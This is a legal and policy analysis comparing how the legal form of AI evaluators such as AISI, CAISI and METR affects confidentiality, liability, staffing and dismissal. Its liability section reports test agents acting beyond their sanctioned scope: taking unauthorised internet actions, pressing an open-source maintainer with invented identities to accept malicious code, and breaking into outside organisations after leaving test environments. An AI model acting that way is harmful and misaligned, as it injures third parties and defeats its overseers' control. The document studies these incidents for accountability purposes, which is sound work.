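CAISI has stronger defences than a nonprofit against demands for its records in private lawsuits. Federal departments' rules, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Touhy* (1951), bar employees from producing official records for such lawsuits without the department's permission. The department can also claim privileges that a nonprofit does not have, and government lawyers handle its response. A small nonprofit would have to pay its own lawyers or rely on the developer to pay them.

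The extra risk to the description is modest, though, because the person suing could usually demand it from the developer. The evaluator's notes matter more, since they may contain test results that the developer never had.

A nonprofit's papers can also become subject to freedom-of-information law when it shares them with a government agency. If METR gives AISI a copy of its notes, someone can request that copy from the British government. Material that METR gives CAISI under a CRADA has the stronger protection in Title 15.

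### Classified material

RAND, a nonprofit, has held classified US material for decades, so a private evaluator could in principle run the tests that need government secrets. A government agency would have to sponsor the evaluator, which cannot apply for permission on its own. The evaluator would also need secure premises, cleared staff and a contract or similar reason to see the material.

The US government also examines foreign ownership and influence. A company with outside investors, such as Apollo, would have to name them, and an evaluator with many foreign staff could assign only some of its staff to the work. Britain similarly requires sponsorship and clearance. When a British nonprofit works as a government contractor, its staff come under the Official Secrets Act 1989, so their legal duty of secrecy is close to that of civil servants.

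Testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge raises a further problem for evaluators without clearance. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. A tester who got a model to produce a workable design might therefore hold restricted information without having received a government secret. It is unclear how far this rule would survive a free-speech challenge, but a small nonprofit would have good reason to leave such tests to a government laboratory.

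Government evaluators face some of these limits too. An uncleared official cannot see classified material, and a cleared one may be unable to explain a finding to the developer's engineers unless the engineers are also cleared. A departmental unit's main advantage is that it already has a sponsor and can more easily use other agencies' secure buildings.

### Testing without sharing the secret

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems if they never received the secret. In March 2026, CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined to study ways of doing this. OpenMined is a US nonprofit that develops open-source software for analysing data across organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

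The work uses OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. In a typical arrangement, the data's owner keeps the real data on its server and gives the researcher a fake version with the same structure. The researcher writes an analysis and tests it on the fake data. The owner then checks the code, runs it on the real data and sends back only the result.

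Testing a frontier model is harder because the developer doesn't want to release the model's weights, and CAISI may not want the developer to see its questions about biological weapons. Those questions could be dangerous in themselves, or the developer could use them to train the model to pass. The test would have to run somewhere neither side can see into and release only agreed results, such as a score.

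Legal form would matter less for confidentiality if the evaluator never held the confidential records. Neither a FOIA request to an agency nor a subpoena to a nonprofit could obtain a record that the organization never held.

But an evaluator that sees only a score can't read the model's reasoning or follow up a strange answer with a new question. It also needs some way to confirm that the developer ran the right model. A developer that can run the test many times may be able to infer some of the questions from changes in the score.

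NIST's announcement lists no frontier developer as a participant, and its examples of what to measure are AI's effects on workers and productivity, not weapons or hacking. The CRADA protects the confidential information of OpenMined, which signed it. A developer that later used the software to test an unreleased model would need its own agreement.

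## Liability for tests that go wrong

When a test goes wrong, the claimant would be the developer if a secret leaks, a stranger if the model harms someone outside the test, and perhaps a customer if the evaluator reports a wrong result that someone relies on. The evaluator's legal form determines whom the claimant can sue, how much money that defendant has and whether government immunity blocks the claim. Harm to strangers was mostly a theoretical worry until the summer of 2026, when agents that AISI was testing acted against real people.

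### The AISI incident

To compare two of its cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models through them 122 times in total. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

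In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the runs but conceded that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

AISI admitted that some prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, that nobody was monitoring the runs live, and that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved. OpenAI (2026) added that AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. Other evaluators can learn from AISI's admissions, but a claimant's lawyers could also use them.

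AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it was resuming most of its testing. It also planned an independent review by METR.

Irregular, a private security lab that tests models for several developers, had a worse accident when it ran hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access but did. As a result, Claude models broke into the three outside organisations that the AI Office later asked Anthropic about. The models reached several hundred rows of live data at one of them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI reported a similar break-in from Irregular's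 tests of OpenAI models.

The developers' published responses did not distinguish between the two evaluators' legal forms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused all outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices, which include blocking internet access by default, checking that each challenge is solvable and monitoring runs live. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests. An evaluator can therefore temporarily lose some access after an accident, whether it is a directorate or a company.

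### Who would pay

As things turned out, there is little to sue AISI for, because a negligence claim requires actual damage. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate claim in such cases. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms, but it would have to show that AISI was bound by terms an AI agent had accepted under a false name, and that GitHub had lost money. GitHub also has little reason to sue, since it helped AISI clean up, and AISI had announced a research partnership with GitHub's owner, Microsoft, in May.

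Suppose instead that the maintainer had approved the code and a software firm using the project had lost £2 million repairing its customers' systems.

Since AISI has no legal personality, the firm would sue the Crown, meaning the British state. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for wrongs by its "servants or agents" much as a private employer would be. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, so the firm would have to show that AISI's staff were careless. The defendant would normally be the responsible department, or the Attorney General if there were reasonable doubt about which department was responsible. The option of suing the Attorney General could be useful after a government reorganisation. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee chair, places the AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business,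 Innovation, Science and Trade.

The Crown can't go bankrupt, and the Act sets no cap on damages. The firm's main difficulty would be that English courts rarely award negligence damages to a stranger for purely financial loss. That rule would protect a nonprofit equally. A minister must also answer to Parliament for a departmental unit. In a statement to MPs, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) included AISI's incident alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

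If CAISI had run the same test, the firm would have a harder time recovering damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under local law. The claimant must first file a claim with the agency, and can't get punitive damages or a jury. The employees are immune for acts within the scope of their jobs. The Act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, so if the firm were British it would have no FTCA claim.

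The Act's most important limit is the discretionary-function exception. The government is immune if the employee had a choice and that choice was of a kind that involves policy, such as weighing safety against cost, even if the employee chose badly. Allowing internet access to make a test more realistic looks like a policy choice. Failing to notice a faulty prompt looks more like ordinary carelessness, though government lawyers would probably argue that CAISI had to decide how much checking to do with limited resources.

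The exception doesn't apply when an employee breaks a binding rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a child had caught polio from a vaccine that regulators had allegedly licensed without the safety data their rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. If CAISI required its staff to check every test environment before use and someone skipped the check, the government would lose much of its protection. This gives CAISI an incentive to write its safety practices as loose guidance. A private tester has no such immunity, but if it broke the practices that Anthropic now asks for, that would be evidence of the tester's negligence.

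The AI Office is also a departmental unit, but claims against it would go to the EU's own courts, which award damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals.

A statutory body's liability depends almost entirely on the act that governs it. Congress excluded the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation that supplies electricity, from the FTCA. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception did not protect it from a suit by a boater injured by a fallen power line. By contrast, Parliament made the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, immune from most damages claims unless it acted in bad faith. A statutory AISI could have either kind of act. Broad immunity might reassure its staff, but it would leave the software firm with nobody to sue except the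 developer.

A state-owned company is liable for its own mistakes. Pralle and colleagues note that limited liability would in principle cap the federal budget's exposure if DE-AISI became a GmbH. This cap protects the government only if the company runs out of money and the government refuses to rescue it. A GmbH needs only €25,000 in share capital, so one funded by annual grants might well be unable to pay £2 million. But a German government seems very unlikely to let its own safety institute go bankrupt to avoid compensating the victim of a hacking test.

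German courts might not respect the cap anyway. Under the constitution, the state is liable when someone it has entrusted with a public office breaches a duty to a third party. The courts have applied this to private inspectors who carry out compulsory vehicle tests, so the state pays for their mistakes. Voluntary model testing looks less like a public office than compulsory vehicle inspection, but a GmbH's lawyers couldn't rule out that a court would treat it as one.

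A nonprofit also pays from its own assets, and its donors and directors are normally not personally liable. Once those assets run out, the software firm depends on insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, so a nonprofit can't assume that an ordinary policy covers a hacking test. It could ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses from claims. A developer has some reason to agree, because it wants the test and can afford the risk. An indemnity from a US agency is much harder to get, because federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended payments that Congress has not funded.

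Developers should care who pays, because they are the other obvious defendant. The software firm could argue that Anthropic was careless in supplying a model without its usual safeguards. If the evaluator were immune or had no money, Anthropic would be the only defendant worth suing. For liability, a British directorate is a safer partner for a developer than CAISI or a small nonprofit, because a victim can sue the Crown, which can pay. There is no sign that developers choose evaluators on this basis, though they have had little reason to think about it until recently.

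### Victims in other countries

AISI's agents worked from British systems but acted on an American platform. An American victim who sued at home would face the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which generally prevents people from suing foreign states in US courts. It has an exception for injuries in the United States, but courts have read this narrowly. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. An appeals court dismissed the claim because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. AISI could make the same argument, and if it succeeded, the victim would have to sue in Britain.

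The US law also covers companies in which a foreign state directly holds a majority of the shares, so turning DE-AISI into a GmbH would not remove this protection. However, the law has an exception for commercial activity. A private British evaluator would not have the protection.

A private evaluator working for a government might hope to share that government's immunity. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar claim in its 2020 *Rina* judgment. The Panamanian-flagged ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Two private Italian organisations in the Rina group had inspected and certified the ship on Panama's behalf. When relatives and survivors sued them in Genoa, the organisations argued that they shared Panama's immunity.

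The court held that immunity did not stop the Italian courts from hearing the case, so long as Rina had not exercised public powers. It left the Genoa court to check this, but its reasoning strongly favoured the claimants. Rina had done technical work for a fee, checking a ship against standards that others had set. A company that tests models for AISI and reports the results would be in much the same position in an EU court. The court did not decide whether Rina had been negligent.

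American law gives a government's own contractors somewhat more protection. They may share the government's immunity if they did what a lawful contract required, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that they lose it if they violate their instructions. An evaluator whose agents act outside the agreed test would probably have exceeded its instructions.

### Computer-misuse law

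Hacking is a crime as well as a civil wrong, but the usual offences depend on what the hacker knew or intended. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, who expects that attributing an agent's intentions to a company will be hard. Another former prosecutor thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

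An evaluator that believed its test environment was sealed has a good defence to a criminal charge. That defence will weaken with time, because after the summer of 2026 no competent tester can claim it never imagined that an agent might leave the test environment.

Civil claims are a more immediate threat. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's hacking law over the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

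The suit relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law, which covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. An evaluator uses the models it tests, so the law covers METR and Irregular as well as OpenAI. Any of them could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else caused it.

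California's attorney general then sued OpenAI in November under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, which don't require proof that anyone meant to hack. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. AISI, too, tested dangerous models without their normal safeguards or live monitoring. If the courts accept the attorney general's theory, lawyers could try it against a private evaluator that did the same in California.

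### The safe-harbour proposal

Evaluators who test a model without the developer's invitation also risk being sued by the developer. Most developers' terms of service forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which is what safety testers try to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warned that developers could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to sue researchers who accessed models in unintended ways. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, so breaking a website's terms is probably not enough for a claim, but a small research group might not want to pay lawyers to settle the question.

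"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that developers make two promises to researchers. The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and the technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. The legal promise could cover only civil claims, since a company can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. The paper therefore recommended that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, legislate.

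Evaluators with access agreements have largely solved this problem by getting permission in advance. METR and AISI don't need Anthropic to promise not to sue them for testing a model, because Anthropic gave them the model to test. Researchers without permission still depend on each developer's policy.

Legislators have done little to help evaluators. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the law on bypassing digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. California's new law removes a defence. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among ten gaps in AI regulation.

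The developers' most recent changes add conditions for testers, such as Anthropic's list of required practices. This is understandable after the summer's incidents, and the 2024 proposal would not have helped much with those anyway. Anthropic can waive its own claims against a tester who breaks its terms, but not the claims of GitHub or a company whose database the model broke into. Only a legislature could limit those claims, and it would need a good reason to make these companies bear the cost of someone else's test.

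### When an evaluator loses the developer's secrets

If an evaluator's carelessness let a rival copy the details of a new training method, the developer might lose far more than most evaluators could pay. Developers already have some experience of leaks through outside firms. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

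A developer with only a non-binding memorandum probably couldn't sue CAISI for breach of contract, but it might have a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the FDA had published a company's manufacturing secrets on its website. An appeals court held that the discretionary-function exception did not block the claim, because secrecy law left officials no choice about publishing them. A theft by hackers would be harder to sue over, since the government could argue that its level of security spending was a policy choice.

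A developer could sue AISI's parent department for breach of confidence, but the Crown Proceedings Act prevents a court from ordering the department to keep the secret. The court can only declare the developer's rights, though British governments normally comply with these declarations. A court could order a nonprofit or a company to stay silent, and if the information is not yet public, that order is worth more to a developer than damages.

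A private evaluator's contract can also set the level of damages in advance. The developer may want unlimited liability, but an evaluator with a few million dollars in the bank could pay only a small part of a large loss. This gives the developer another reason to keep its most valuable material on its own servers.

### When the evaluator gets it wrong

If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, someone injured by a weapon made with the model's help might sue the evaluator. A company that bought the model because of the evaluator's finding might also sue.

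AISI said in 2024 that the science of evaluations was still too young for them to work as certification. This caution also helps AISI legally, since anyone suing it would struggle to argue that they reasonably relied on a guarantee it had refused to give.

Governments are also protected from claims over bad advice. The FTCA excludes claims based on misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court used this exclusion to reject a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house after a careless federal appraisal. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), it held that aviation officials were immune when they certified aircraft after only spot checks, even though a fire later killed most of the people aboard one of the planes.

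Britain reached a similar result without a special immunity. In *Reeman v. Department of Transport* (1997), a government surveyor had wrongly certified a fishing boat as stable. Later buyers found it was almost worthless, but the Court of Appeal held that the department was not liable to them, because the certificate was meant to promote safety at sea, not to protect buyers' money. A business that lost money on an unsafe model would face the same objection if it sued over an AISI evaluation, though a person with physical injuries would have a stronger case.

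Private certifiers are more exposed to liability. The German company TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. After PIP collapsed in 2010, thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, which still had money. TÜV Rheinland replied that it had checked PIP's processes, as EU rules required, and that PIP had deceived it too.

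Courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier was liable. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act if it saw evidence that something was wrong. The court left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim that year, then accepted in a 2020 case that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court ruled against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. Appeal courts found the company negligent in 2021.

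For now, AI evaluators face less liability risk than TÜV Rheinland did. PIP needed TÜV Rheinland's certificate to sell implants in the EU, whereas no developer needs METR's approval to release a model. The leading developers are also still solvent, so a victim would normally sue them first. The risk would grow if a law required developers to get an outside evaluator's approval before release, particularly for private evaluators without a government's protection.

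An evaluator can reduce that risk by stating exactly what it checked. METR said it had not tried to verify whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the thresholds in Anthropic's policies. That statement is useful to readers and would also help METR in court. It would help less if METR had seen signs of danger and ignored them, because the Court of Justice said a certifier must act when it sees such signs.

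## Pay, hiring, dismissal and budgets, and the case for a state-owned company

An evaluator depends largely on its staff to keep a developer's secrets and to notice when an agent has left its test environment. Legal form may therefore affect access indirectly. If a state-owned company can pay more than a ministry, it may attract better testers, and developers may show those testers more. But a government can also raise pay inside a ministry, and developers may not choose evaluators by the quality of their staff.

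### Whether better staff get more access

A skilled tester can learn more from the same access. Someone who has trained large models knows which data might bring out a suppressed ability, and can tell a real finding from a fault in the test. The developer then gets a report its engineers can use, which is much of the benefit of a voluntary test.

AISI's record fits this explanation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. The cards could understate CAISI's work, though, because it may have reported vulnerabilities that nobody published.

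But the amount of access doesn't closely follow staff numbers. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.6, while the much larger AISI had 3 working days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset", but AISI lost its early access for 17 days in September 2026 even though its staff were just as skilled as before.

Access also helps attract staff. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers, lists pre-release access to several frontier models among the benefits of working there. Some researchers probably accept lower pay because they can study models that nobody else outside the developers can use. Evaluators with good access therefore tend to have good staff, even if developers give little weight to who the staff are when granting access.

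There is less evidence about security. Developers rarely explain how they judge whether an evaluator can keep a secret. After the accidents of summer 2026, Anthropic asked testers to adopt practices such as live monitoring, which require competent staff. But AISI had over 100 technical staff when its agents escaped, so hiring good researchers is not enough.

An evaluator probably needs a certain number of skilled people before a developer will take it seriously. Once it has them, launch schedules and politics seem to affect access more than another ten researchers would.

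### What the evaluators pay

AISI offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605, which looks like ordinary civil-service pay. A "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles it. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 at that level. The allowance doesn't count towards the pension, so it costs the government less than an equal rise in base salary.

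The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, lists a salary range of £100,000 to £162,500 for the person who leads AISI alongside its chief research officer. A senior researcher can therefore earn more than a new director. Ministries don't usually allow this, so the government was evidently willing to make a large exception to its pay rules for AISI.

NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) lists a CAISI salary of $121,785 to $197,200 in February 2026. Two months earlier, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a research post at $120,579 to $195,200. Each upper figure matches that year's legal ceiling on most federal salaries. NIST can't simply offer a good candidate more, but Congress could raise the limit for CAISI without changing its legal form.

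The AI Office uses the EU's pay grades. Specialists on temporary contracts typically start at €4,000 to €5,000 a month before allowances. They pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, which makes their pay hard to compare with salaries elsewhere.

METR sets its own pay and has advertised some research posts at more than $250,000. But not all nonprofits pay well. In August 2026 The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a British research charity, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a fixed-term post in its defence and national security directorate, which is less than AISI's lowest technical salary. METR can pay more because its donors give it enough money and accept that it will be spent on salaries.

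A for-profit company such as Apollo can also offer employees shares. METR cannot, because a nonprofit has no owners, and a company wholly owned by the German state could do so only if the state gave up part of its ownership. This difference in legal form favours investor-owned companies over the state-owned kind that Germany is considering.

All of these evaluators compete for staff with the developers, which often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. No plausible civil-service allowance would match the developers' pay, so public evaluators have to rely partly on people who join for other reasons.

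| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical pay | £65,000–£145,000 | $121,785–$197,200 | EU grades, often from €4,000–€5,000 a month | Its own scale, with some posts above $250,000 |
| Nationality | Almost any for most technical posts | US citizens only | Normally EU citizens | No general restriction |
| Security clearance | Depends on the post | Depends on the post | Depends on the post | Only for classified work |
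| Conflicts of interest | Civil-service rules on interests and later jobs | Financial disclosure on joining and every year | EU rules on interests, outside work and later jobs | Its own policies and its contracts |

### How quickly they can hire

British law normally requires civil servants to win their jobs in a fair and open competition. In AISI's field, new hires usually start work one week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service recruitment. The commission can exempt appointments from the competition rule if the needs of the service justify it, and AISI asked for its help in 2024.

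Departments can already approve exceptions of up to two years themselves for posts below Pay Band 2, which is normally a director's level in a ministry, according to a letter from the Civil Service Commission (2024). For higher posts, they need the commission's approval. AISI wanted to pay some engineers at that higher level, and getting approval for each one would be slow.

The commission therefore gave AISI "class approvals", which approved appointments to agreed kinds of role before AISI had identified the candidates. AISI had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report back. The commission later increased the number of exceptions AISI's department could use, and offered class approvals to other organisations.

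The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments between April and October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, several research engineers and a chief information security officer. The list omits people whose names the commission withheld, so there may have been more. DSIT's *Response* to an information request confirms that AISI's technical staff account for many of the department's exceptions at lower levels too.

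All 15 appointments were for 24 months, which let AISI hire faster but gave it less continuity. The first will end around April 2027 unless AISI gets an extension or the appointees win their jobs in open competition. Turnover could affect access, because developers' staff come to know and trust particular testers.

Some CAISI job notices use a different shortcut, "direct-hire authority", which NIST can use because it has a severe shortage of candidates. This lets NIST hire without ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. But it kept the February 2026 advertisement open for 20 days, almost three times as long as AISI's competitors take to complete the whole hiring process. AISI's own process can include two skills tests and four interviews, so it probably takes more than a week too.

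A fast hiring procedure only helps an evaluator that has jobs to offer. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September 2026, says none of CAISI's six teams is hiring. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page listed no technical vacancies that autumn either. CAISI can still bring people in without employing them, and ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI planned to use guest researchers and work with nonprofits.

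### Citizenship, clearance and conflicts of interest

CAISI employs only US citizens. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for most technical roles and can sponsor their visas, so it can choose from many more candidates. Both are units of government departments, so the difference comes from national rules rather than legal form.

AISI's hiring rules are stricter for more sensitive work. Some engineering posts in its chemical and biological team are open only to British nationals, who must pass a security check and may need a higher clearance that usually requires about ten years' residence in the UK. AISI sponsors successful candidates through the process. But for one CAISI post on hacking, NIST required applicants to already hold a current top-secret clearance, which excludes almost everybody who has spent their career at an AI developer.

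Because its staff are US citizens, CAISI could also keep testing with all its employees if the US government again barred foreign nationals from using a model, as it did through export controls in June 2026.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in this field, because the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them. AISI advertises that its staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An evaluator can manage the risk by making staff sell their shares and keeping them away from tests of a former employer's models.

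CAISI's technical staff must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting, and another every year. Federal law also makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances. British civil servants must declare relevant interests and may need permission to take certain jobs after leaving. EU staff must tell their institution about any job they take in the two years after leaving, and the institution can forbid it.

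No comparable law covers METR's staff. US tax law stops a nonprofit from enriching its insiders, but otherwise METR has to write its own rules. A developer could require stricter ones in its contract, and would have good reason to if METR hired someone from a rival. This part of staffing does depend on legal form, although a nonprofit can copy the civil-service rules.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

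In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Transformer reported that Burns was out four days into the job. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official told the outlet that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

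MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* recounts that the Washington Post reported the White House wanted Burns gone after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, since an official can lose a job during onboarding for political reasons. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. If the concern was a conflict of interest, though, the administration could have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, so having worked for a developer evidently doesn't disqualify someone.

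Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July, about three months after Fall took over, that Fall was resigning, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, and asked the department to explain. The department has described Fall's departure only as a resignation.

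CAISI may lose more of its senior people. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials from CAISI to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage CAISI. A White House official blamed the plan on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

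CAISI doesn't seem to have lost access because of these changes. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, shortly after Burns left. Developers have strong reasons to cooperate with their own government whoever runs its testing centre. The turnover could still make the testing worse, because a developer's engineers can't build much of a relationship with a director who leaves after three months.

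AISI's leadership has also been unsettled. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, and the government was still advertising for a permanent director in June 2026. AISI tested several major models in the meantime. Its chief research officer shares the leadership with the director, so its scientific work had steadier leadership than CAISI's.

### Protection from dismissal

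An administration can replace CAISI's head easily because no act of Congress creates the post or gives its holder a fixed term. A statute could make dismissal harder. The British act that set up the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster, prevents the chancellor from dismissing its chair without a parliamentary committee's consent. Parliament could protect the head of a statutory AISI in the same way, but statutory status alone would not guarantee this, because the act could let a minister dismiss the head at will.

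American statutes now protect officials less reliably against dismissal. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court let the president remove members of two federal boards while they challenged their dismissals, although the boards' statutes allowed removal only for specific reasons. Even if Congress gave CAISI's director similar protection, a president might dismiss the director anyway and win in court.

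The shareholders of a German GmbH can dismiss its managing director at any time without giving a reason, unless the company's articles require a serious one. The director may be able to claim the rest of the salary due under the contract, but cannot insist on keeping the job. If DE-AISI were a GmbH with the federal government as its only shareholder, a minister could remove its head about as quickly as the Trump administration removed Burns.

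A federal authority does not necessarily do better. In 2022 the German interior minister barred Arne Schönbohm, then president of the BSI, from carrying out his duties after a television programme alleged links to Russian intelligence. The BSI lost its president almost overnight, although Schönbohm's strong job security as a civil servant meant that he kept a public salary, eventually as the head of a training academy.

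METR's board, not a minister, decides who runs METR. Of the four legal forms, the nonprofit most clearly protects its leader from political dismissal, although a board can dismiss a leader just as abruptly. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman without warning, then reinstated him within five days. A government can also pressure a nonprofit through its funding, or by asking developers not to work with it.

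Ordinary researchers also need protection, particularly if they report something that a minister or developer dislikes. In Britain, unfair dismissal law covers civil servants and the staff of companies and charities. Employees currently qualify after two years, which will fall to six months from January 2027. In Germany, a GmbH with more than ten employees needs a legally valid reason to dismiss anyone who has worked there for over six months. Moving a British or German researcher from a ministry to a state-owned company would therefore affect their protection against dismissal less than one might expect, unless they were a tenured civil servant.

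The legal form matters more for American researchers. A US nonprofit can dismiss most of its employees for any reason that isn't illegal. Federal employees have traditionally had better protection once they finish a trial period. But CAISI may put new recruits through a one-year trial and must then end their employment unless somebody certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". A recruit who spends that year testing politically sensitive models may be cautious about what to report.

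### How budgets limit staffing

AISI has £66 million a year and about 200 staff, or roughly £330,000 per person. That is more than twice its highest technical salary, so AISI can pay its staff and still fund computing, contractors and grants to outside researchers.

Transformer puts CAISI's budget for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology. If CAISI has about 60 employees, which is consistent with AISI having more than three times as many, its budget is about $250,000 per person. A researcher on $190,000 with a federal pension and health insurance would take nearly all of that. CAISI can borrow staff and computers from other agencies, and developers bear some of the cost of giving it access, but it has little to spend on work of its own.

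Putting CAISI into law would not solve this problem by itself. The House bill that would do so would also raise its funding, but only to $20 million, because House rules stopped the committee from going higher. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. Congress could give CAISI that sum without changing its legal form, or make it a statutory body and leave it underfunded. A secure legal basis might still help recruitment, since people are more likely to leave a well-paid job for an institute they expect to exist in three years.

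Departmental units also depend on their ministry's priorities. British ministers can move money from AISI to another part of the department, within limits set by Parliament and the Treasury. A nonprofit doesn't face that risk and can save money from one year to the next. METR, for example, could keep a donation until a developer offered it access to a model. But its donors can stop giving without any parliamentary debate.

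### The German proposal

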